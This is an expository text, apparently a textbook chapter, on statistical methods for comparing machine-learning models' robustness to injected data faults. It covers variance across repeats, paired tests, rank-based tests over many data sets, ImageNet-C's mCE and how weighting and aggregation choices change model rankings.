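Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of chance variation on five tasks, from classifying photographs to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they retrained the model 200 times, varying only that source. Redrawing the training and test records changed the scores most. A network's random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training records. They also repeated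 three automatic tuning methods 20 times each, and chance in the search caused about as much variance as the starting weights.

These experiments had no injected faults, so they did not measure the additional variation that comes from choosing which records to damage. A fault-injection study has to measure that variation itself.

| What changes between repeats | What the spread then includes |
|---|---|
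| Training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) | luck in training |
| Faulty copy | which records the fault hits |
| Split into training and test set | which records the model learns from and which it has to predict |
| Search for settings | luck in tuning |
| Data set | differences between one problem and another |

Varying only the training seed is easy and common, but it can make the result look more precise than it is. Suppose the choice of damaged records contributes a variance of 3 and the training seed contributes 1, both in squared percentage points. A researcher with enough computing time for 20 trainings might make one faulty copy and train on it with 20 seeds. The mean then has a variance of 3 + 1/20, or 3.05, because all 20 runs use the same damaged records. With 20 faulty copies and one training on each, the variance is (3 + 1)/20, or 0.2. The standard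 error falls from 1.7 points to 0.4 for about the same computing time.

Bouthillier and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. When they varied only the starting weights, averaging any number of runs was at best about as reliable as averaging two fully independent runs with separate tuning. When they varied everything except the tuning, the average was as reliable as that of 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs of this kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred with separate tuning.

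### Two meanings of "error variance"

Researchers use "error variance" both for the variance of a score over repeated runs and for the variance of the individual prediction errors within one run. The first measures how much the result would change if someone repeated the experiment. The second measures how unevenly a trained model performs across test records.

In the introductory example of a model that predicts times, the errors were 1, 0 and −2 minutes. Their mean is −1/3 and their variance is 14/9, or about 1.6. The mean squared error (MSE), 5/3, is this variance plus the square of the mean. A model whose errors vary this much can still have the same MSE after every retraining.

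Neither variance can replace the loss. If a wrongly set clock adds five minutes to every time in the training data, the model will probably predict times that are five minutes too late. Both variances stay about the same, but if the errors averaged zero before, the MSE rises by 25.

In classification, every answer is right or wrong, so the variance over test records is a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. It adds nothing to what the accuracy already shows, but it determines how much the score depends on the choice of test records. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the variance over questions in this way to calculate standard errors for language models. For a classifier with 84% accuracy on 1,000 records, the standard error is

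√(0.84 × 0.16 / 1000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points.

Retraining the model more often can't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same 1,000 records.

### Giving every model the same faulty copies

Some faulty copies are harder to learn from than others for almost any model. If model A gets a hard copy and model B gets an easier one, A looks more fragile than it is. Pairing prevents this by giving both models the same split and the same faulty copy in each repeat. The researcher subtracts one model's result from the other's, then averages the differences across repeats.

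For two results X and Y, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If each model's loss has a standard deviation of 2 points and the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 4 + 4 − 6.4, or 1.6, and the standard deviation is 1.3 points. Without pairing, the covariance is zero, so the variance is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.8 points. Ten paired repeats are then as precise as 50 unpaired ones. (An appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues gives the unpaired standard deviation as the sum of the two, which would be 4 points, but it is the variances that add up.)

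When two models are tested on the same faulty copies, a researcher can pair their results and detect a difference with very few runs. The classifier in the introduction to fault injection lost 6, 4, 10, 5 and 5 points on five faulty copies. Suppose a second classifier loses 4, 3, 7, 4 and 2 points on the same copies. The average losses are 6 and 4. If the researcher ignores the pairing, the 95% interval for the difference is 2 ± 3.1 points, which includes zero. But the differences on the individual copies are 2, 1, 3, 1 and 3, which give an interval of 2 ± 1.2 points, which excludes zero. Both classifiers did worst on the third copy, so the first classifier's 10-point loss was largely due to that copy being hard.

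Pairing helps only to the extent that both models do worse on the same damaged copies. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that a paired comparison is no better than an ordinary one if the two models' results are uncorrelated, and by the formula above a negative correlation makes it worse. The wrong labels that harm a decision tree may not be the ones that harm a support vector machine (SVM), so the correlation is worth reporting. Pairing the starting weights of two networks with different structures makes little sense, though Bouthillier and colleagues expect it to do no harm. Saving the damaged copies is a safer way to give both models the same faults than relying on a shared seed, because two programs may use the same random numbers in a different order.

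Researchers can also pair the models' results by test record. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 records right, including 50 that B gets wrong, and B gets 880 right, including 30 that A gets wrong. Treating the scores as independent gives the 2-point gap a standard error of 1.4 points. Pairing reduces it to 0.9 points because the records on which the models agree cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable, since it needs no further runs.

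Repeatedly splitting one data set creates a different problem. The training sets overlap and so do the test sets, so the repeats are not independent. *Beyond Differences* (2026) uses a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. If J repeats give paired differences with a variance of s², the usual formula puts the variance of their mean at s²/J. The corrected value is

s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train).

With an 80/20 split and ten repeats, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 instead of 0.1, which makes the standard error almost twice as large. Even unlimited repeats would only reduce the bracket to 0.25, equivalent to the precision of four independent samples, so beyond a certain point the researcher needs more data to improve precision.

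### How often does one model win?

An average difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues propose counting the share of runs in which one model beats the other, and regard a share of 75% as large enough to matter. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about three quarters of the differences that met this standard. Counting wins over 50 runs missed about 30% and gave false alarms in about 5% of cases. They calculate that 29 runs are enough to detect a share of 75% reliably.

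A true share of 60% could pass their rule, which requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 50% but only the upper end to be above 75%. The share also depends on whether the runs are paired. With the standard deviations above and normally distributed differences, a model with a true advantage of one point wins 79% of paired runs but only 64% of unpaired ones.

### Many data sets

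An experiment on one data set can't show that one kind of model is generally more fragile than another, however many runs it includes. Demšar (2006) emphasises in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that the sample size for such a claim is the number of data sets. Ten faulty copies of each of 15 data sets therefore give 15 observations, not 150, though the copies do make each observation more reliable.

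Averaging losses over data sets is risky, because one extreme result can dominate and a one-point loss may matter on one problem but not on another. Demšar recommends tests based on ranks. To compare two models, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the data sets by the size of the difference between the models, then adds up the ranks of the data sets on which each model did better. In one of Demšar's examples, which used 14 data sets, a tuned decision tree had a rank sum of 93, against 12 for the same algorithm without tuning. With 14 data sets, a difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so this difference is significant.

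The sign test is simpler and only counts wins. In the label-noise study by Sáez and colleagues, the C4.5 decision tree had a lower relative loss of accuracy (RLA) than the SVM on 23 of 32 data sets. Two equally robust classifiers would produce such an uneven split only about 2% of the time. This supports the conclusion that the SVM was more vulnerable, but not that C4.5 was the better choice for noisy data, since each was more accurate under noise on 16 data sets.

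A few data sets can't support strong conclusions about which model is better. If two equally good models are compared on five data sets, one of them will win on all five one time in 16. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five data sets.

With three or more models, the Friedman test ranks the models on each data set and compares their average ranks. Suppose three models have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 for their losses on 15 data sets. If they were equally robust, each would be expected to average 2. With k models, N data sets and average ranks R, the statistic is

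χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4] = 15 × (12.5 − 12) = 7.5.

Demšar prefers a corrected version,

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²) = 105/22.5 ≈ 4.7.

The critical value is 3.3, so the models probably differ. The Nemenyi test then shows which pairs do. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) = 2.343 × √(12/90) ≈ 0.86.

The factor q depends on the number of models and corrects for testing every pair. The best and worst models are 1.0 apart, which is enough for a significant difference. The middle model is only 0.5 from each, so the data don't show whether it differs from them. With 60 data sets, the critical difference would be 0.43 and all three pairs would differ significantly.

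Because these tests compare models within each data set, they avoid the problem in the *Fault Lines* analysis of variance, where differences between data sets hid the effect of the noise. However, *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows that their result for two models can depend on which other models are included. In one example, A and B each win on half the data sets, and every direct test finds no difference between them. When three more models are added, A's average rank is 2 and B's is 3.5, a significant difference. This can happen if the added models rank between A and B whenever A wins but not when B wins. A test that uses only the scores of A and B doesn't have this problem.

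The Nemenyi test also often misses real differences when there are few data sets, as *MARS* (2026) points out. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, describe more powerful ways to compare all pairs. Average ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. A model that loses 0.1 points less than its rival on nine data sets and 20 points more on the tenth has the better average rank, but few users would want it. Researchers should report the losses next to the ranks.

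### When the clean scores differ

Ranks don't solve the problem of unequal clean scores, which also affects RLA and the equalized loss of accuracy (ELA). *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines effective robustness as the difference between a model's score under changed conditions and the score expected from its clean accuracy.

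To find the expected score, they took 78 standard image classifiers, trained without any special measures for robustness. They plotted each one's accuracy under changed conditions, such as on newly collected photographs, against its accuracy on the usual test set. On a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy a by ln(a/(1 − a)), the points lay close to a straight line. If β(A0) is the accuracy that the line predicts for a clean score A0, effective robustness is

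ρ = Ax − β(A0).

In one of their examples, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the changed conditions but loses 14 points instead of 5. If these conditions halve a standard model's odds of a correct answer, a standard model that starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to 67% (2 to 1), and one that starts at 90% (9 to 1) would fall to 82% (4.5 to 1). The first model would then be about 8 points better than expected and the second about 6 points worse.

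A protective technique may give a model good effective robustness by lowering its clean score, and with it the accuracy expected under changed conditions. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the model's accuracy under changed conditions minus that of the same model without the technique. On a test with small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness, which the group gives for one common type of network, averaged −8.5 points, so the technique on average made those networks less accurate on this test.

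A fault-injection study can use the same method, with a separate line for each fault and severity. This is difficult with only three models, because each one strongly influences the line the researcher uses to judge it. One way to get more points is to train each model on smaller and smaller subsets of the data.

Later work has found two limits that matter for data faults. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Whichever dataset supplied the clean test set, the models trained on the other one seemed more robust, because they did worse on the unfamiliar clean test and so were expected to score lower on shifted data. Predicting from both clean scores removed much of this apparent advantage.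 In a similar comparison on small photographs, it shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same problem could arise when comparing a model trained only on the researcher's table with one that someone else has trained on other data.

The second limit is that a line fitted to models trained on clean data may be wrong for models trained on noisy labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, in a data set where the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on a test set without the misleading clue. With clean labels, or when the networks hadn't memorised all the noisy labels, higher accuracy on familiar data went with higher accuracy on that test set.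 Researchers should plot the points for both clean and noisy labels before they rely on the line.

### Whether to tune again on the faulty data

The best settings for clean data may be poor ones for noisy labels, when a model that fits individual records less closely often does better. Keeping the clean settings and tuning again are both legitimate, but they answer different questions:

| Settings | Question |
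|---|---|
| Tuned once, on clean data | How much worse does this configuration get if faults appear unnoticed? |
| Tuned again on faulty data, with faulty validation records | How well can a developer do who has only the faulty data? |
| Tuned again on faulty data, with checked validation records | How well can a developer do who has a small set of reliable records? |

Retuning the models under a fault can change which one performs better. Suppose A scores 90% on clean data and B scores 88%. Under a fault, with the settings chosen on clean data, A falls to 80% and B to 83%, so A loses twice as much as B and ends up behind. With retuning, A reaches 85% and B reaches 84%, so A loses only one point more than B and ends up ahead. A is then fragile when its user doesn't know about the fault, but a good choice for someone who does.

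With 200 trials per search and ten faulty copies, tuning separately on each copy takes about 2,000 trainings, compared with 210 for one search followed by ten runs. A compromise is to tune once at each severity, on an extra faulty copy that is left out of the comparison. Every model should get the same number of trials, and no trial should use the test set.

### A procedure for comparing models

1. Before running anything, write down the faults, severities and metric, the smallest difference that would matter, and whether the claim is about losses or about scores under faults.
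2. Split the data, make the faulty copies and save them. Give every model the same ones.
3. Decide which of the tuning questions to answer, and give every model the same number of trials.
4. In each repeat, use a new split, a new faulty copy and a new training seed. Train every model on both the clean and the faulty version, and save every answer. If only the data in use are faulty, train on clean data and damage the test records.
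5. After about ten repeats, calculate the standard deviation, s, of the paired difference in loss. To estimate the difference to within ±h points, about (2s/h)² independent repeats are necessary. With s at 1.3 and h at 0.5, that is 27. If the repeats re-split one data set, apply the correction for overlap.
6. Allow for the number of comparisons. Three models, five faults and four severities make 60, of which about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first that fails.
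7. Report each model's clean score, score under faults and loss. If the clean scores differ and there are enough models to fit a line, add effective robustness.
8. For a general claim, average the repeats on each data set first. Then use the Wilcoxon test for two models, or the Friedman test followed by comparisons of pairs for more.

The conclusion should cover only what the experiment tested. An experiment can support "model A lost 2 points more than model B with 20% random label noise on this data set" without supporting "model A is more vulnerable".

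### When the degradation curves cross

A comparison at one severity may not hold at another. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of ten kinds of sensor failure, fixed the size of the disturbance, so it doesn't show whether the models would rank differently at another size. If the models' curves do cross, the first thing to check is whether they plot scores or losses, because score curves and loss curves can cross at different severities.

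In the earlier invented example of label noise, models P and Q have both lost two points at 10% noise, and P loses more than Q beyond that. But P remains more accurate until about 22% noise, where the straight lines between the measured points cross. Between 10% and 22%, P is therefore both more vulnerable and more accurate.

The crossing point is an estimate. To see how uncertain it is, the researcher can resample the repeats with replacement a thousand times, each time recalculating both average curves and noting where they cross. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the same kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, for the difference between two models. If the middle 95% of the crossing points run from 17% to 27%, a user who expects 20% noise can't tell from the experiment which model will be more accurate. Testing more severities between 10% and 30% would narrow that range.

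A user who doesn't know how severe the faults will be can weight each model's results by how likely each severity is. If there is a 70% chance of 10% noise and a 30% chance of 30% noise, P's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 74%, or 88.0%, and Q's is 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 83%, or 86.5%. Their expected accuracies are equal when the chance of 30% noise is 40%, and Q's is higher above that. The user only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 40%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

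## What a single robustness score hides

Testing several models under many faults and severities produces a lot of numbers, and most benchmarks reduce them to one per model. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It tests image classifiers on faults in the images they receive in use. Its 15 corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four kinds of "weather" (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severities, so there are 75 damaged copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data, so developers should not train their classifiers on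 these corruptions.

### Two averages, both divided by AlexNet's errors

Some corruptions make pictures much harder to recognise than others. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E is a classifier's average error rate over the five severities of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE = E / E(AlexNet).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

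A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any picture. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images, E₀:

relative CE = (E − E₀) / (E(AlexNet) − E₀(AlexNet)).

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. These are some of the 2019 results, in percent:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
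| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures, and that robustness had barely changed. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine more features inside the network, improved on both measures. These networks are now old, and the figures are of historical interest only.

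The paper also lists AlexNet's error for each corruption, so readers can undo the division. Averaged over all 75 copies, AlexNet's accuracy falls 35 points, from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's falls 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%. These similar losses agree with the relative mCE. But ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by relative loss of accuracy (RLA), losing 49% of its clean accuracy while AlexNet loses 63%. The odds of a correct answer, which effective robustness is based on, fall to about a fifth of their clean value for both networks. The conclusion that robustness barely changed therefore holds for points and odds, but not for the share of accuracy lost.

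The mCE is scaled by AlexNet's errors, so it isn't an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but misclassifies about 61% of the damaged pictures. Subtracting the clean error from the mCE is therefore misleading. It gives 56.5 for AlexNet and 52.8 for ResNet-50, which makes ResNet-50 look more robust although its accuracy drops by more points. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) reports a gap of this kind for its own method. If its mCE is also scaled by AlexNet's errors, the gap mixes two units. The paper also averages over 19 corruptions instead of 15, so its scores aren't comparable with the original mCE scores.

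### The choice of reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet. But two baselines can rank the same models differently. Suppose models X and Y have these error rates, and two possible reference models, R and S, have error rates of 20% and 80% (R) and 40% and 40% (S) under brightness and noise:

| | Error, brightness | Error, noise | Average ratio to R | Average ratio to S |
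|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 60% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Y | 20% | 40% | 75% | 75% |

X scores better than Y if the researcher divides by R's errors, but worse if the researcher divides by S's. This happens because dividing by a reference model's error gives extra weight to the faults that model handles well. With R, one point of error under brightness counts four times as much as one point under noise, while with S they count equally.

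The mCE divides a model's error under each corruption by AlexNet's, which averages 56.5% under brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise (random coloured specks). A point of error under brightness therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise. In effect, the mCE is a weighted average error with 9.1% of the weight on brightness and 5.6% on impulse noise, where equal weights would be 6.7%. The relative mCE gives brightness 3.8 times the weight of impulse noise, because it divides by the rise in AlexNet's error from clean data, which is 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise.

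The seven networks in the paper's main table rank in the same order by plain average error as by mCE, so using AlexNet as the reference didn't distort their ranking. The choice of reference does affect how large the differences look. With AlexNet as the reference, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 5% worse than AlexNet's, but with ResNet-50 as the reference, AlexNet's would be only about 1% better.

Using the geometric mean of the ratios instead of the ordinary average solves the problem, because the reference's errors cancel when two models are compared. The geometric mean of X's errors is √(10 × 60), or 24.5, and that of Y's is √(20 × 40), or 28.3, so X is better whatever the reference. But lowering an error rate from 2% to 1% then counts as much as lowering it from 60% to 30%, although the first prevents far fewer mistakes. A simpler remedy is to report the plain average error next to the mCE,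 as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does. That paper also notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences between published scores.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines mCE with any baseline model instead of a fixed reference, and has a language model pick corruptions that suit a described use. This makes the score more relevant to that use, but an mCE from one use gives no information about an mCE from another.

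### ImageNet-C in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large general-purpose vision model, claims the best ImageNet-C result in its comparison. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, includes the benchmark among the tests for methods that keep adjusting a model while it is in use. But ImageNet-C is now often one of several tests. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) averages the mCE over four sets of corrupted images, two of which add 22 newer corruptions in total.

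The most serious criticism of ImageNet-C is that current models may have already seen its kinds of corruption in training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models learn from huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such damage before. The paper introduces a new test with six deliberately artificial distortions, such as replacing small tiles of a photograph with other pictures of similar colour. The accuracy of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on this test, compared with about 10 on other common tests, so it separates good models from mediocre ones more clearly.

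How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is used for. The owner of a blurry security camera needs a model that copes with blur, even if it does so only because it has seen a lot of it. But ImageNet-C has lost much of its value for researchers who want to know how a model will handle unexpected damage. LAION-C is better suited to that purpose but less relevant to everyday use, since few users will ever receive a photograph made of tiles.

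An average also hides large differences between distortions on the new test. One large model scored 88.2% when Li and colleagues changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern and 24.6% when they covered the picture with stickers. Its average over the six distortions was 57%, more than 30 points from both scores.

Averaging over severities also hides differences. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels and found that the models' ranking changed with the level. The labels "mild" and "severe" aren't comparable between faults either, just as equal percentages of missing values and wrong labels aren't. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 kinds and degrees of damage. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest glass blur lowered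 it by 8.1.

Saxena and colleagues also report each model's worst loss and the share of settings in which it loses more than a tenth of its accuracy, because averages can hide rare but serious failures. On one set of 869 questions, Molmo2-8B loses less accuracy than InternVL3.5-4B on average (about 2.1 points against 3.5) but more in the worst case (33.9 points against 30.5). With so few questions, the worst-case difference could be due to chance, but each model's worst loss is at least eight times its average loss.

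### Three models, three winners

An invented example with four faults shows how much the choice of summary matters. All scores are accuracies in percent:

| Model | Clean | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 | Fault 4 | Mean under faults | Worst | Average rank | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 87 | **87** | **86** | 1.75 | 8 |
| B | 90 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 75 | 85 | 75 | **1.50** | 5 |
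| C | 84 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 81 | 2.75 | **2** |

A has the best mean and the best worst case, B has the best average rank, and C has the smallest drop, so each model's developers could truthfully claim that theirs is the most robust.

C is the easiest to rule out because, despite its small drop, it is less accurate than A on clean data and under every fault.

The choice between A and B is less obvious. B is better under three of the four faults, but only by one or two points, and it is 12 points worse under the fourth. B has the better average rank, which doesn't reflect the size of these differences, while A has the better mean.

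The result can also depend on which other models are included, as with the rank-based tests for many data sets. Suppose the researchers add two weak models, D and E, which score 80% and 79% under every fault. Both beat B under fault 4, so B drops from third to fifth on that fault and its average rank goes from 1.50 to 2.00. A's average rank stays at 1.75, so A is now first, even though neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

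### Counting one weakness twice

Adding a fault that closely resembles an existing one can have the same effect. If the test contained two versions of fault 4, B's average rank would be 1.8 and A's 1.6, so A would again overtake B. The ranking by mean can change too. With three versions of fault 4, C would average 82.3% and B 81.7%, which would put C ahead.

ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so its score may count the same weakness several times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) measures this by training networks on images with one corruption and testing them on another. Two corruptions overlap if training on each makes a network more robust to the other. By this measure, robustness to blur affects the ImageNet-C result more than robustness to changes in brightness. Dividing by AlexNet's errors partly offsets this by giving brightness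 the largest weight of any single corruption, 9.1%, but the four blurs together still have 25.5%.

A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), argues that each corruption in a benchmark should overlap with the rest about as much as any other does. This makes sense for a test of general robustness, but if half of a user's damaged pictures are blurred, blur should have half the weight. The main problem is that nobody chose the weights in ImageNet-C. They depend on how many variants of each corruption were easy to program and how well a network from 2012 handled them.

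Averaging within each family of corruptions first, and then across families, would stop a long list of blurs from dominating the score, but the score would then depend on how the benchmark's designers grouped the corruptions. ImageNet-C, for example, counts brightness as weather and contrast as a digital effect, though both alter a picture's tones. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises such benchmarks for grouping corruptions by design convention instead of by how they arise when a camera takes and processes a picture.

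### Arrow's theorem

The switch from B to A is an example of a problem that economists know from elections. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for machine learning, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. In a robustness test, each fault is a voter. With at least three models and three faults, no method that uses only the rankings can satisfy all of these:

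- No single fault decides the overall order regardless of the others.
- If one model beats another under every fault, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare under each fault, and not on which other models are in the test.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Average rank breaks the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example in which three models are ranked from best to worst on nine tasks: L1, L2, L3 on four tasks, L2, L3, L1 on three, and L3, L1, L2 on two. If a model earns one win for each model it beats on each task, L1 and L2 tie with 10 wins each. They then add L4, which ranks directly behind L2 on every task. L2 beats L4 nine times, but L1 beats it only six times, so L2 now leads L1 by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17).

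Comparing two models at a time by which one does better on a majority of tasks removes the influence of other models, but it doesn't always produce an overall order. In this example, L1 beats L2 on six tasks, L2 beats L3 on seven, and L3 beats L1 on five, so each model loses to another.

This happens with real data too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 23 language models on 57 school and university subjects by accuracy and by measures of efficiency such as answering time. They found majority cycles in 51 subjects. When they ordered the models by average rank instead, adding one more model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

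The theorem rules out a method that works for every combination of rankings, but real rankings may have more structure. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent order if, for instance, the models can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that they checked. It also holds for models A, B and C, in the order B, A, C, so majority voting puts B first, and adding D and E doesn't change that. But a consistent order isn't necessarily useful, because majority voting still ignores the size of B's 12-point loss to A under fault 4.

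Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves. A's mean is 87% and B's is 85% however many other models are in the test. But averaging assumes that a percentage point means the same under every fault. Zhang and Hardt warn that a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average. To test this, they replaced some of each task's labels with random ones in benchmarks that average scores. Like wrong labels in any test set, the random labels shrink the gaps between models on a task without reversing them on average, so the task has less influence on the final ranking.

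On one leaderboard of 100 language models and six tasks, the most damaging choice of label noise reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. This test was extreme because it could randomise almost all of a task's labels, which amounts to removing the task. When at least half of the labels had to stay intact, the noise still reversed 13% of the pairs. Rankings were least stable on benchmarks where the models' relative performance varied most between tasks (the correlation was 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores). A single robustness score therefore depends most on the choice of weights when models have different weaknesses, which is also when a full table of results is most useful.

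### When a weighted score is justified

A single robustness score helps people who can install only one model and need to know which is best. It can also make selective reporting harder. ImageNet-C gives 75 results per classifier, and the developer of a mediocre model can usually find a few on which it does well. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave preventing this kind of cherry-picking as one reason for a fixed benchmark. A single score helps prevent it only if researchers choose the score before they see the results, since a developer could otherwise pick the summary that makes a model look best.

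The score with the clearest meaning is the expected cost of errors per case. If p is how often a condition occurs, k is the cost of an error under it, and A is the model's accuracy under it (as a fraction), then

expected cost = sum of p × k × (1 − A) over all conditions,

where "no fault" is one of the conditions. If every error costs the same, ranking by this score is the same as ranking by expected accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in much the same way, as average accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency. But the mCE doesn't measure this, because it weights every corruption by AlexNet's errors and leaves out clean pictures.

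Suppose every case has one of the four faults, the first three are equally common and all errors are equally serious. B is on average 4/3 points more accurate than A under the first three faults and 12 points less accurate under the fourth, so B is the better choice if fault 4 makes up less than 10% of cases. If an error under fault 4 is three times as serious as any other, that limit falls to about 3.6%. If more than about 21% of cases are free of faults, A is better even if fault 4 never occurs, because A is five points more accurate on clean data.

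This calculation is justified when three things are true. The user must have a reasonable estimate of how often each fault occurs and how severe it is, preferably from records of the system in which the model will run. The costs must be comparable, so that fewer errors in one place make up for more in another. The same model must be best across the plausible range of frequencies and costs. If the user estimates the share of fault 4 at between 5% and 15%, the limit of 10% is in the middle of that range, and more data about the fault would be more useful than a more precise score.

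A weighted sum is unsuitable when some failures are unacceptable, because good performance on common faults can compensate for them. It is better to first set a minimum, such as 80% accuracy under every fault, which excludes B, and then compare the remaining models. The same applies when the harm falls on different people. If wrong labels make a model miss illnesses mainly among poor patients, a small improvement for everyone else may outweigh this in the sum without helping the patients whose illnesses the model misses.

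The designers of a public benchmark can't know how often each fault will occur in a user's system or how much harm it will do. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves those judgements to the user. It tests forecasting models under eight sensor faults, such as drift and missing data, and reports each model's error on clean data, its error under the worst fault, and the increase in error that the worst fault causes. The models with the lowest error on clean data didn't always have the lowest error under faults. The paper also advises users to test a model against the faults recorded in their own system before they rely on it.

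Anyone who publishes a weighted score should also report the frequencies and costs it uses, where they came from, and how much they could change before a different model ranked first. If the score uses a reference model, they should report that model's errors too. Above all, readers need each model's clean score and its score for each fault at each severity, with the run-to-run spread. A hospital and a car maker can then apply their own weights to the same table and may reasonably choose different models.
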